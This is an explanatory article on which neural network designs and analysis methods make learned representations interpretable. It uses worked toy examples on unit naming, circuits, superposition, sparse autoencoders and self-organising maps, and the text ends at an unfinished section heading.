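# Which neural network architectures make learned representations interpretable

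## What it means for a network's internal representation to be interpretable

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple elements joined by connections of different strengths. A training procedure sets those strengths using examples, rather than a programmer writing them. The people who build a network can read every number inside it, but it is seldom obvious what the numbers mean. Interpretability is the study of what they mean. Most researchers in the field try to find out what the parts of an already trained network do. A smaller line of work, some of it much older, changes the network's design so that its parts are easier to understand from the start. For example, a designer may arrange the internal elements on a map or let only a few of them be active at once.

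### A network with two hidden units

A staircase lamp might have one switch at the bottom and one at the top, and be on when exactly one switch is up. A network that predicts whether the lamp is on receives two inputs, each 1 for up and 0 for down, and passes them to its *units*. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the products and a constant, and (in a common design) outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. This output is the unit's *activation*.

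Let unit A add the two inputs, and let unit B add them and subtract 1. The network outputs A minus twice B. With both switches down, A is 0, B's sum of -1 becomes 0, and the output is 0. With one up, A is 1, B is 0 and the output is 1. With both up, A is 2, B is 1 and the output is 0 again, as it should be. Units A and B form a *hidden layer* between input and output.

A person set the weights here. In practice, a training program starts with random weights, compares the network's output with the right answer, and calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error. It then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process for millions of examples.

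The correct answers specify only the lamp's state, so hidden units other than A and B could work as well. For example, unit C could compute the first input minus the second, unit D could compute the second minus the first, and the output could add the two. This network also makes no errors, but C responds when only the bottom switch is raised and D when only the top switch is raised, whereas A counted the raised switches and B detected when both were raised. Training that only reduces error gives no reason to prefer either solution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes the general point: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

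Current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then alternates between two types of layer. An attention layer brings in information from other tokens, giving some more weight than others. A feed-forward layer processes each token separately, using a hidden layer much like the lamp network's but thousands of units wide. Each layer adds its result to the token's list rather than replacing it, so a researcher can study what a single layer contributed. The model uses the final list to calculate a probability for each possible next token.

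### Three senses of the word

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and argued that it covers several distinct ideas. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, observe that there is still no precise notion of a valid interpretation.

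Three senses of "interpretable" matter for hidden units. A unit is interpretable if a person can name what it responds to, as with B and "both switches up". A computation is interpretable if a person can follow it from unit to unit and see why one step leads to the next. A decision is interpretable if a person can predict it, or can find the faulty step behind it and correct it. Lipton uses "decomposability" to mean that every part of a model has an intuitive meaning, and "simulatability" to mean that a person can step through the model in reasonable time. Mechanistic interpretability concerns the second sense, following a computation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

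The lamp network is interpretable in all of these senses, but mainly because it is tiny. A larger system can be interpretable in one sense but not another. Each node of a decision tree may have a plain label, such as a blood-pressure threshold, but nobody can keep ten thousand nodes in mind, and Lipton notes that a compact neural network could be more transparent than such a tree. Most people can predict what a good cat detector will do with a photograph without knowing how it works.

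### Naming a unit, and how a name can mislead

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the naming of units in 2023: one language model described a unit from the texts that excited it, then used the description to predict the unit's activation on every token of other texts. Later versions ask a simpler question. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, followed this procedure with a small model trained on children's stories:

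1. Run the network over a large body of text and record the unit's activations.
2. Show a language model the passages with the highest activations and ask for a description of what excites the unit.
3. Collect twenty held-out passages, ten on which the unit is active and ten on which it is silent.
4. Give the language model the description and the twenty passages, without the activations, and ask which passages excite the unit.
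5. Take the share of correct answers as the score, and average over many units (100 in this case).

Half the passages are active, so guessing scores 0.5. A description that leads to 17 correct answers out of 20 scores 0.85. With an uneven split, a judge can score above 0.5 without using the description. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders (separate networks that rewrite a trained model's activations as sums of a few learned features), uses ten random sequences and four chosen for their activation. If the random ones are all inactive, a judge who always answers "inactive" scores 0.71.

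A wrong name for a unit can still get a high score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows why with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit that responds to pets is active on the first three. Its candidate names score as follows.

| Proposed name | Share of exciting pictures that fit the name | Share of fitting pictures that excite the unit | Overlap |
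|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The right name for a unit is the one with the greatest overlap, which is the number of pictures that both fit the name and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either. Suppose a unit responds to all pets and nothing else. Looking only at the pictures that activate it can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", because they all fit both names. Looking only at the pictures that fit a name can't distinguish "pet" from "dog", because all pictures of dogs activate the unit too. Overlap is highest for "pet" because it counts both kinds of mismatch.

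Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks. The Missing Labels Test randomly deletes half of the correct concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds random labels until the concept has twice as many, which makes it too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Of 18 measures, only five passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, F1-score, overlap and the area under the precision-recall curve. Passing is a minimum requirement and does not prove that a measure is good.

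The five-step procedure above averages the success rates on active and silent passages. This score amounts to what Oikarinen and colleagues call balanced accuracy, which failed the Extra Labels Test. With real units, it dropped noticeably in only about 54% of cases. It failed because active passages are rare. Suppose a unit responds to one passage in 10,000, and its proposed name covers those passages plus an equal number on which the unit is silent. All ten active passages fit the name, and each silent passage has about a one in 10,000 chance of fitting it. The expected score is therefore above 0.9999, even though the unit is silent on half of the passages the name covers. The overlap would be 0.5. Random silent passages will almost never expose the error, but silent passages that closely resemble the active ones would.

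Names can also be too narrow. A *polysemantic* unit responds to several unrelated features, and if the passages in step 2 all show the same one, the description will leave out the rest. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that units can appear to respond to a single feature at their highest activations but turn out to be polysemantic across the broader range. Drawing examples from the whole range does not fully solve this problem, because Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that the descriptions then sometimes become too broad to be useful.

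The test material can also let a judge score well without using the description. In a variant called fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks fit the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing runs for 500 sparse-autoencoder features and tried a rule that answers yes whenever the middle token is marked, regardless of the description. The rule scored 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software, and the few items that could show whether the language models used this shortcut gave no sign that they did. Chen's advice still seems right that a score should be reported alongside the best score obtainable without the description and the score for a shuffled description. Passages without marks, as in the five-step procedure, do not offer this shortcut.

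Scores from different papers are hard to compare. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on two language models and found that the choice of text, the random draw of examples, the describing model and the wording together affected scores more than the autoencoder's architecture did. The architectures they tested were similar, and a larger design change could well have a larger effect. Still, a difference in scores between two networks is informative mainly when one team tested both with the same procedure.

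People can sometimes recognize which texts activate a feature without being given a label for it. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes an intruder test, in which subjects try to pick out the one text that does not activate a feature from a set of texts that otherwise do. Across 56 autoencoder features, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their accuracy rose to 78% when the other texts were those that activated the feature most strongly.

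A name based on the inputs that activate a unit leaves out the unit's effect on the model's output, no matter who chooses the name. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words related to reputation, but that can't be described simply in terms of the text that activates it. They had to intervene on the model to discover the feature's effect on the output.

### Following a computation

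A *circuit* is the subset of units and connections said to carry out one behaviour. Researchers check such a claim using *ablation*, in which they replace a unit's activation with zero or its average and observe the output.

In the lamp network, the apparent effect of replacing unit B's value depends on the replacement and on which cases are tested. Setting B to zero makes the output 2 instead of 0 when both switches are up, but leaves the other three cases correct. An experimenter who tested only those three would conclude that B does nothing. Replacing B with its average over the four cases, 0.25, makes all four outputs wrong.

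Ablation can test two different claims. A circuit is *necessary* if the behaviour breaks down without it, and *sufficient* if the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated. Korznikov and colleagues express both as ratios of the probability that a language model gives to some next word:

faithfulness = probability with only the circuit intact ÷ probability in the full model

completeness = probability with only the circuit ablated ÷ probability in the full model

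Suppose the full model gives the word a probability of 0.90, the circuit alone gives 0.81, and the model without the circuit gives 0.18. Faithfulness is then 0.9 and completeness 0.2. The ideal faithfulness is 1, while the ideal completeness is, confusingly, 0. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the ablated units were lowering the word's probability.

According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour. One cause is redundancy. If two units do the same job, ablating only one changes nothing, so each looks unnecessary even though removing both would disrupt the behaviour.

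Circuit size, the number of units required to reach a preset level of faithfulness, is a useful measure of how much a person would have to read. It falls if the experimenter sets a lower faithfulness threshold. It also depends on what counts as a part, since some researchers draw circuits from whole attention layers and others from single units, and on whether the circuit has to explain one sentence or a whole task. If nobody can tell what the units represent, a circuit of eleven is not much easier to understand than a circuit of a hundred.

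### Predicting and correcting a decision

Testing whether people can predict a model requires experiments with people. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a survey that measured this by the share of multiple-choice questions respondents answered correctly. The questions covered a formula's output and how it behaves as one variable moves through an interval. No standard protocol for such studies existed. These studies also have a weakness: a subject who knows the material can predict an accurate model by working out the right answer, so the informative cases are those where the model is wrong.

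Interpretability matters most for correcting errors that testing misses. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk. In the hospital's records they did die less often, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. The prediction would therefore look accurate when tested on the same records. Only someone who can see that asthma lowers the predicted risk, and who knows why, can fix the model before the hospital uses it to decide who gets treated first.

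For a hidden layer, the equivalent test is to change an activation manually and check whether the output changes as the unit's name would suggest. *The Coming of Age of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning Models* (Lisboa, Saralajew and colleagues, 2021) recommends a more demanding test, which measures whether explanations improve expert users' decisions on a real task. This comes closest to what most people want from interpretability, but it takes far more work than asking a language model to sort twenty passages.

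### Constraints before training, analysis after it

Lisboa and colleagues call a model *ante hoc* interpretable if its design makes its decisions easy for experts to follow, and *post hoc* explainable if experts need additional tools to follow them once the model is finished. They class self-organising maps, prototype methods and additive models as ante hoc interpretable.

Post hoc analysis has the great advantage of working on networks people already use, but its results may not be unique. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that the features a sparse autoencoder finds are not the only way to decompose a network's activity. Constraining the network beforehand lets researchers study the network's own units. But a constraint only limits what those units can do, so researchers still need to check whether a unit means what its designer intended, using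 the same tests as for any other network.

A designer can apply the constraint in three places. The *architecture* comprises the units, their connections and the function each unit computes. The *training objective* is the quantity that training reduces, usually the error alone. The *learning rule* determines how the weights change in response to examples. In the lamp example, if the architecture lets only the more active hidden unit pass on its activation, the solution with A and B fails because it needs both units when both switches are up. The solution with C and D still works because they are never active together. Total activation over the four cases is 5 for A and B but 2 for C and D, so adding a small penalty on activation to the training objective would also favour C and D, provided the weights could not grow to compensate.

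Published designs often change more than one of these at once, which makes it hard to tell what produced a gain. Korznikov and colleagues changed the architecture by building a transformer in which only a few feed-forward units can be active at a time, but they also changed the training procedure by giving fresh random weights, every 1,000 steps, to units that had almost never been active. They compared their network with two ordinary ones, one of the same width and one with the same prediction error. The second comparison, between *loss-matched* networks, is useful because a network that predicts badly may be easy to interpret only because it has learned little.

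## The ordinary multilayer network

In an ordinary multilayer network, each unit feeds every unit in the next layer, and training changes the weights only to reduce output error. The lamp network had two equally good solutions with different hidden units. A simpler kind of network, whose units pass on their totals unchanged instead of setting negative ones to zero, has infinitely many such solutions, and a few lines of algebra show why.

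### Why the error does not fix what a unit means

Let x be the list of inputs, W the table of weights into the hidden layer and V the table of weights out of it. The hidden activations are then h = Wx, and the output is y = Vh. Take any table of numbers M whose effect another table, M⁻¹, can undo. Replace W with MW, and replace V with VM⁻¹:

new hidden activations = MWx = Mh

new output = VM⁻¹Mh = Vh = y

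The output and error are the same for every input, but the hidden units now compute something different. Suppose one hidden unit gives the size of a house and another gives its age. M could turn these into their sum and difference. The next layer can recover the size by adding the two new activations and halving the result, and the age by subtracting the second from the first and halving. The network works equally well with these mixtures, although neither has an obvious meaning.

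We can picture a layer's activations as a point in a space with one axis per unit. A *direction* in this space is a weighted combination of units, and an axis is a direction that involves only one unit. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make the change-of-basis argument about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model. They say that such a layer has no privileged basis, meaning that its axes are no more special than any other directions. The list of numbers that a transformer carries from layer to layer also has no privileged basis. Many training programs penalise the sum of the squared weights, but this only narrows the choice of M, because M can still be a rotation and rotations leave that sum unchanged.

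Setting each unit's total to zero when it is negative removes most of this freedom. Suppose the totals of two units are 1 and -1, so the units output 1 and 0. If the units instead computed the sum and difference of these totals, 0 and 2, both would pass through unchanged because neither is negative. The next layer would then recover 1 and -1 instead of 1 and 0, and the network's output would be wrong. The only changes that work for all possible totals are reordering the units and multiplying a unit's activation by a positive number, which the next layer can divide out. Neither affects which inputs excite a unit.

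Individual units in such a layer are therefore special, and it makes sense to ask what each one means. But the error does not determine what a unit means, as the lamp network's two solutions show. A unit that mixes two concepts adds nothing to the error if the next layer can use the mixture. Elhage and colleagues accordingly treat a privileged basis as necessary for interpretable units, but warn that features often do not line up with the units even in a layer that has a privileged basis.

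### Three features in two units

Another obstacle is that a layer may encode more features than it has units, so the features cannot each have their own unit. This is called *superposition*. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a typical layer as having many more units than features active at once, many more features than units, and many more possible combinations of features than features.

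The smallest interesting case has three features and two units. Elhage and colleagues studied it with a network that squeezes a list of features into a smaller hidden layer and then tries to reconstruct the list. The hidden units can be negative here, and only the final readouts turn negative totals into zero. Give the features directions 120 degrees apart:

feature 1 = (1, 0)

feature 2 = (-0.5, 0.87)

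feature 3 = (-0.5, -0.87)

The hidden activations are the sum of the active features' directions. To read out a feature, the network multiplies each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the products. When only feature 1 is active, the readout for feature 2 is 1 × -0.5 + 0 × 0.87 = -0.5, which the network sets to zero.

| Active features | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Totals for features 1, 2, 3 | Final readouts |
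|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, -0.5, -0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | -0.5 | 0.87 | -0.5, 1, -0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | -0.5 | -0.87 | -0.5, -0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, -1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers any single feature perfectly. When two are active, it recovers the right two at half strength, and when all three are active, its output is the same as when none are. Unit 1 responds to all three features and unit 2 responds to two of them. However the triangle is rotated, each unit responds to at least two features, because a unit is unaffected by a feature only if the feature's direction is at right angles to the unit's axis, and at most one of the three directions can be.

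Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the rest, and measure error by the sum of the squared differences. The triangle has no error with one feature active, an error of 0.5 with two and an error of 3 with all three, so its average error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. An alternative gives features 1 and 2 a unit each and always outputs the average, p, for feature 3. Its average error is p - p². The triangle has a lower average error when p is below one third. At p = 0.05, the triangle's error is 0.0039 and the alternative's is 0.0475, while at p = 0.5 they are 0.56 and 0.25.

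Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks rather than setting the weights by hand. They trained networks with two hidden units on five features of unequal importance. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Networks without the final nonlinearity never stored more features than they had hidden units.

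Elhage and colleagues also found that features which never occur together tend to share a dimension, pointing in opposite directions, while features that often occur together tend to be at right angles. This could explain why polysemantic units in real networks often respond to unrelated things. They caution that it's very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, whose true features nobody knows.

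### Counting the readable units

Image networks were the first in which researchers could count the units with a recognisable meaning. Most of these networks are convolutional, meaning that each unit applies the same weights to every small patch of the image and produces a map of activations. Like the ordinary network, they learn without any constraint on what their hidden units represent.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared the units of such networks with 1,197 visual concepts, such as objects, textures and colours, using images labelled mostly at the pixel level. For each unit, they marked the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% and calculated their overlap with the regions labelled with each concept. They counted a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if the overlap was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, because if the marked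 and labelled regions are equal in area, only about 8% of each needs to coincide. They report that stricter thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

Human raters checked the names that Network Dissection gave to units of AlexNet, an image network. They looked at the image patches that most excited each unit and judged whether a proposed name fitted. In the last convolutional layer, 194 of the 256 units had a human-written name on which raters agreed. For these units, raters accepted 71% of the names from Network Dissection, compared with 91% of the human-written names in a second round. The gap was wider in the first layer, at 37% and 82%, partly because the list of concepts had few names for simple visual patterns.

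Bau and colleagues then tested an earlier claim that random combinations of units are as interpretable as single units. They applied a random rotation to the 256 activations in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. This loses no information or accuracy, because the rest of the network can undo the rotation, as in the change-of-basis argument. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. The longer version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), concludes that units are significantly more interpretable than one would expect of an arbitrary basis.

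Training produced some readable units, although reducing the error did not require them. The nonlinearity is a plausible reason, but the rotation experiment did not test what caused the alignment. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, noticeably reduced the number of detectors while raising accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the axes.

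Among standard designs, ResNet had the most distinct detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Bau and colleagues suggest that depth helps, but the layers compared also differ in width. When they tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units, it had many more detectors and the network was almost as accurate. This is consistent with crowding having forced concepts to share units, although they had also removed the fully connected layers that follow. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts.

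The training task also affected which detectors a network learned. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more detectors than networks trained to recognise objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects that help identify it. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white images had almost no colour detectors, since it never received colour as an input. A unit's meaning seems to depend on which concepts help with the task, and these may not be the concepts an investigator cares about.

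### Whether larger networks are easier to read

More units could relieve the crowding that leads to superposition, and better networks might come to rely on the same features as people. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether larger scale makes units easier to interpret. They compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The study collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units.

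Participants scored about 80% for every network. None of the nine was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest, and participants scored slightly lower for the newest designs. The networks' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85% and had no clear relationship with participants' scores.

This result and Bau and colleagues' finding that deeper networks have more detectors can both hold, because the studies measured different things. Bau and colleagues counted concepts in one layer, while Zimmermann and colleagues sampled units from many layers and measured how predictable each was. A wide layer can contain more detectors without its typical unit becoming more predictable.

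People also understood the units less well than the 80% suggests. The new images in the main test were the ones that activated a unit most and least. For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with images from less extreme parts of the range, starting at the 99th percentile. Scores fell sharply, to little better than guessing when the examples were synthetic images generated to excite the unit. Participants had learned what excites a unit most, which was a poor guide to its behaviour even slightly below its maximum. Within these networks, units that were active less often were not noticeably easier to interpret, which is relevant to designs that limit activity.

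A later experiment casts doubt on using this test to compare networks. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range. These reveal almost nothing about what excites the unit, so participants should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% on a ResNet and 53.6% on a vision transformer, probably by ruling out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples. In the original study, the ResNet had scored 83% and the transformer 80%, which puts the transformer further above its new baseline. The claim that modern networks are slightly less readable is therefore shaky, but the test still provides no evidence that scale makes networks much more readable.

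Colin and colleagues designed tasks that leave no wrong answer to rule out. Participants clicked on the part of a new image where they thought a feature appeared, or described the feature in words. Their scores for clicking, where chance is 50, were:

| Vision transformer | Training | Score for locating a feature |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | labelled images | 80.3 |
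| CLIP | images with text | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | unlabelled images | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | images with text | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | unlabelled images | 71 |

The four general-purpose models all scored below ViT-B, the network of the same size trained on labels. Their descriptions were also less consistent between participants. Interpretability did not correlate with performance on any of the tasks, although six models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which were the hardest to locate. This is another reason to test whether people understand a feature instead of asking them if it makes sense.

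These scores are for sparse autoencoder features, which Colin and colleagues used because they considered the networks' units too polysemantic to compare fairly. Their choice reflects a widespread view that the structure of an ordinary network is readable, but not unit by unit.

### Structure that does not sit in units

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define a feature as a direction in activation space, so a single unit is a special case. On this view, a layer's activations are a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give an example in which "dogs" is (2.0, -0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), so "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5). Neither 2.6 nor 1.5 is meaningful by itself, but anyone who knows the vectors for the two words can explain the pair as their sum.

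But addition ignores order, so adding the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" gives the same result for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". McCoy and colleagues propose that networks solve this with something close to a *tensor product representation*, an idea from cognitive science. Each word (a filler) has a vector, and so does each position (a role). Multiplying every number in a filler's vector by every number in its role's vector gives a table of numbers for each word, and the representation is the sum of these tables.

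For example, let "cats" be (1, 1) and "dogs" (1, -1), and let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, -1). Leaving out the verb:

cats as subject = (1, 1, 1, 1)

dogs as object = (1, -1, -1, 1)

cats chase dogs = (2, 0, 0, 2)

dogs chase cats = (2, 0, 0, -2)

All four units respond to both words in both roles, so none has a simple name. The subject is still easy to recover by averaging the first two numbers and then the last two. This gives (1, 1), which is "cats", for the first sentence and (1, -1), which is "dogs", for the second.

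To test whether trained networks have this structure, McCoy and colleagues fit a formula of this kind to a network's hidden activations. They then replace the activations with the formula's values and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer. The formula ends with an arbitrary linear transformation because the network's axes may be scrambled.

They trained several types of network, including ordinary multilayer ones, to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. When the formula paired each letter with its position counted from both ends, the ordinary networks averaged more than 99% entirely correct answers on each task. A formula that recorded the letters but not their positions did badly, and so did one that identified a letter's position by its neighbours. The neighbour formula had 729 roles to fit and the successful one had only 21, so success was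 not just a matter of having more numbers to adjust.

The same approach worked on seven language models. In GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, McCoy and colleagues replaced the representations of the input across all layers, and the model's answers to arithmetic, logic, code and grammar problems stayed largely the same. They could also edit the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the input were "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This is good evidence that the model uses the structure, since editing an unused pattern would not change its behaviour in the predicted way.

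This is strong evidence against the idea that an ordinary network is unreadable. But the investigators had to propose the fillers and roles themselves, which is much easier for lists and short sentences than for something like a loan decision. A formula can also succeed even if it distinguishes more roles than the network does, and it describes the finished representation but not how the network computes it. The analysis of GPT-OSS alone took more than 3,000 hours of processor time.

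### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no such proposal. It is the main method for looking for unknown features in a network after training, and it works in four steps:

1. Run the finished network on many inputs and record the activations of one layer.
2. Train a second network to turn each list of activations into a much longer list, in which only a few numbers may be non-zero. These numbers are the feature activations.
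3. Have it reconstruct the original list by multiplying each feature's activation by that feature's direction and adding the results. Training adjusts both steps to make the reconstruction accurate.
4. Name the features by looking at the inputs that activate them, as one would with units.

Some versions enforce the limit in step 2 with a penalty on total activation, while others keep only a fixed number of the largest activations. For their larger vision transformers, Colin and colleagues used 7,680 features, ten times the number of units, and kept 38 active for each image patch.

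Superposition causes this limit. In the triangle example, an autoencoder with three features pointing in the right directions would turn unit activations of (-0.5, 0.87) into feature 2 alone. Some evidence suggests that autoencoder features are easier to name than units. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), a study of how language models store facts, gave features from the output of feed-forward layers an interpretability score of about 0.6, roughly four times the score for units. Naming thousands of features requires automation. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing the 7,000 or so units of GoogLeNet on people would cost about $25,000. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), using open-source models and switching from predicting activations to sorting passages made automated scoring about 150 times cheaper.

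But the features an autoencoder finds may not be the ones the network uses. When features 1 and 2 of the triangle are both active, the unit activations are (0.5, 0.87). This point is as far from zero as a single feature at full strength, and its direction is different from those of the three features. An autoencoder with room for a fourth feature could therefore represent the pair with one active feature instead of two. If the pair occurs often, training favours this solution because it rewards keeping few features active, and the investigator sees a single "1 and 2" feature where the data had two. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* also notes that some features may not be single directions, and an autoencoder that assigns one direction to each feature will describe these awkwardly.

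The reconstruction is also imperfect, so replacing the original activations with it can make the network perform worse. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) finds that, across existing methods, cleaner features usually come with a less faithful copy of the network. It also classes standard autoencoders as unstable, because repeated training runs give different features. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) points out that units belong to the network itself, so a researcher can remove one and see what changes, or repeat the same reading at a later stage of training. Researchers lose these advantages when they read a second trained model instead. The paper doesn't claim that units are better than learned features.

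DUNE is an attempt to avoid the reconstruction error by splitting the units themselves. Suppose a unit responds to dogs, violins and oceans. The method collects the image regions that excite the unit most and records how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to each response. Dogs and violins presumably excite it through different earlier units, so the contributions fall into groups. The method then replaces the unit with one subunit per group and divides the incoming weights so that the subunits' totals always add up to the original total, which leaves the network's output unchanged. Bağcı and colleagues report that the subunits are about as coherent as the best existing alternatives, or more so, across several image models. Like the tests of Zimmermann and colleagues, though, the grouping relies on the inputs that excite a unit most. Because the method splits one unit at a time,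 a feature spread over many units also remains spread over many subunits.

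## The self-organising map

A self-organising map is a single layer whose training makes its units readable, whereas sparse autoencoders are used to look for readable features in a network that is already trained. Each unit in the map has a fixed place on a grid, usually a two-dimensional one, and training makes neighbouring units respond to similar inputs. Teuvo Kohonen, in *Essentials of the self-organizing map* (2013), dates his invention of the method to around 1981–82. He was inspired by brain maps, areas of the cortex where a cell's location corresponds to the stimulus it responds to.

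### The training rule

Each unit has one weight for every number in the input, so its weights describe a point in the same space as the data. The weights can start at random, although Kohonen recommends spreading them evenly over the two directions in which the data vary most. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Take an input x and find the unit c whose weights are closest to it, usually by straight-line distance. This is the *best-matching unit*.
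2. Move the weights w_i of every unit i towards the input: new w_i = w_i + a · h(c,i) · (x − w_i).
3. Slightly reduce the learning rate a and the width of the neighbourhood, then take another input.

The neighbourhood function h(c,i) is 1 for the best-matching unit and falls with distance on the grid. A common choice is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the number of grid steps between c and i and σ is the width. With σ = 1, an adjacent unit gets a factor of 0.61 and a unit two steps away gets 0.14.

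For example, take three units in a row and the input 0.6. Let the learning rate be 0.5 and let h be 0.5 for adjacent units.

| Unit | Old weight | Distance from input | a · h | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.825 |

Unit 2 is the best match and moves halfway to the input, while its neighbours each move a quarter of the way. Because all three move towards the same point, the gaps between neighbours shrink from 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.25 and 0.275.

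Kohonen advises starting with σ at about half the grid's diameter, so that most of the map moves together and settles into a rough order. After about 1,000 steps σ should be small, and the weights then need roughly ten times as many steps to settle. σ should never reach zero, because each input would then move only its best match and the process would no longer order the units. It would become ordinary clustering, in which a unit is no more related to its neighbours than to distant units.

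For practical work, Kohonen recommends a batch version that needs no learning rate and converges about ten times faster. It assigns every input to its best-matching unit, then replaces each unit's weights with an average of the inputs assigned to it and its neighbours. This can repair a map that starts in the wrong order. Let the inputs be 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and count a neighbour's inputs at half weight:

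| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| After one round | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| After two rounds | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The weights are in order after one round, and after the second they stop changing.

Ubukata, Notsu and Honda (2026), in *Self-Organizing Maps with Optimized Latent Positions*, point out that the classical rule does not generally minimise any single smooth objective, because the best-matching unit changes abruptly as an input crosses the boundary between two units. People who train maps therefore have to judge them by several separate measures, without the single final training error available for an ordinary network.

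### Why the units are readable

The first reason is that a unit's weights have the same format as the data. vanderZwaag, Spaanenburg and Slump (2003), in *Translating feed-forward nets to SOM-like maps*, contrasted this with feed-forward networks and proposed converting them into a map-like form because their internal workings are hard to see. Scaudo, D'Abrusco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Organizing Maps for the Exploration and Classification of X-Ray Sources*, trained a map of 40 by 40 units on 36,904 detections by the Chandra space telescope. Eleven numbers describe each detection, including the temperature fitted to its spectrum and the probability that its brightness varied. Each unit's weights are therefore also eleven such numbers, which an astronomer can read as a description of a typical detection.

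A *component plane* is a picture of the grid in which each unit is coloured by its value for one weight (*TabSOM*, 2026). Comparing component planes shows which properties go together. On the Chandra map, the detections most likely to be variable lie in the lower left corner, and those in a large area at the upper right have many high-energy X-rays and little sign of variability.

The second reason is that neighbouring units hold similar examples, so understanding one unit helps with the units around it. In an ordinary layer, knowing what one unit does doesn't help explain the unit listed next to it. The change-of-basis argument doesn't apply to a map, because a map compares its weights directly with the data, and mixing the weights would move them away from the inputs they match. Only the orientation of the grid is arbitrary, since a mirror image of a map is equally good.

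### A map of an encyclopaedia

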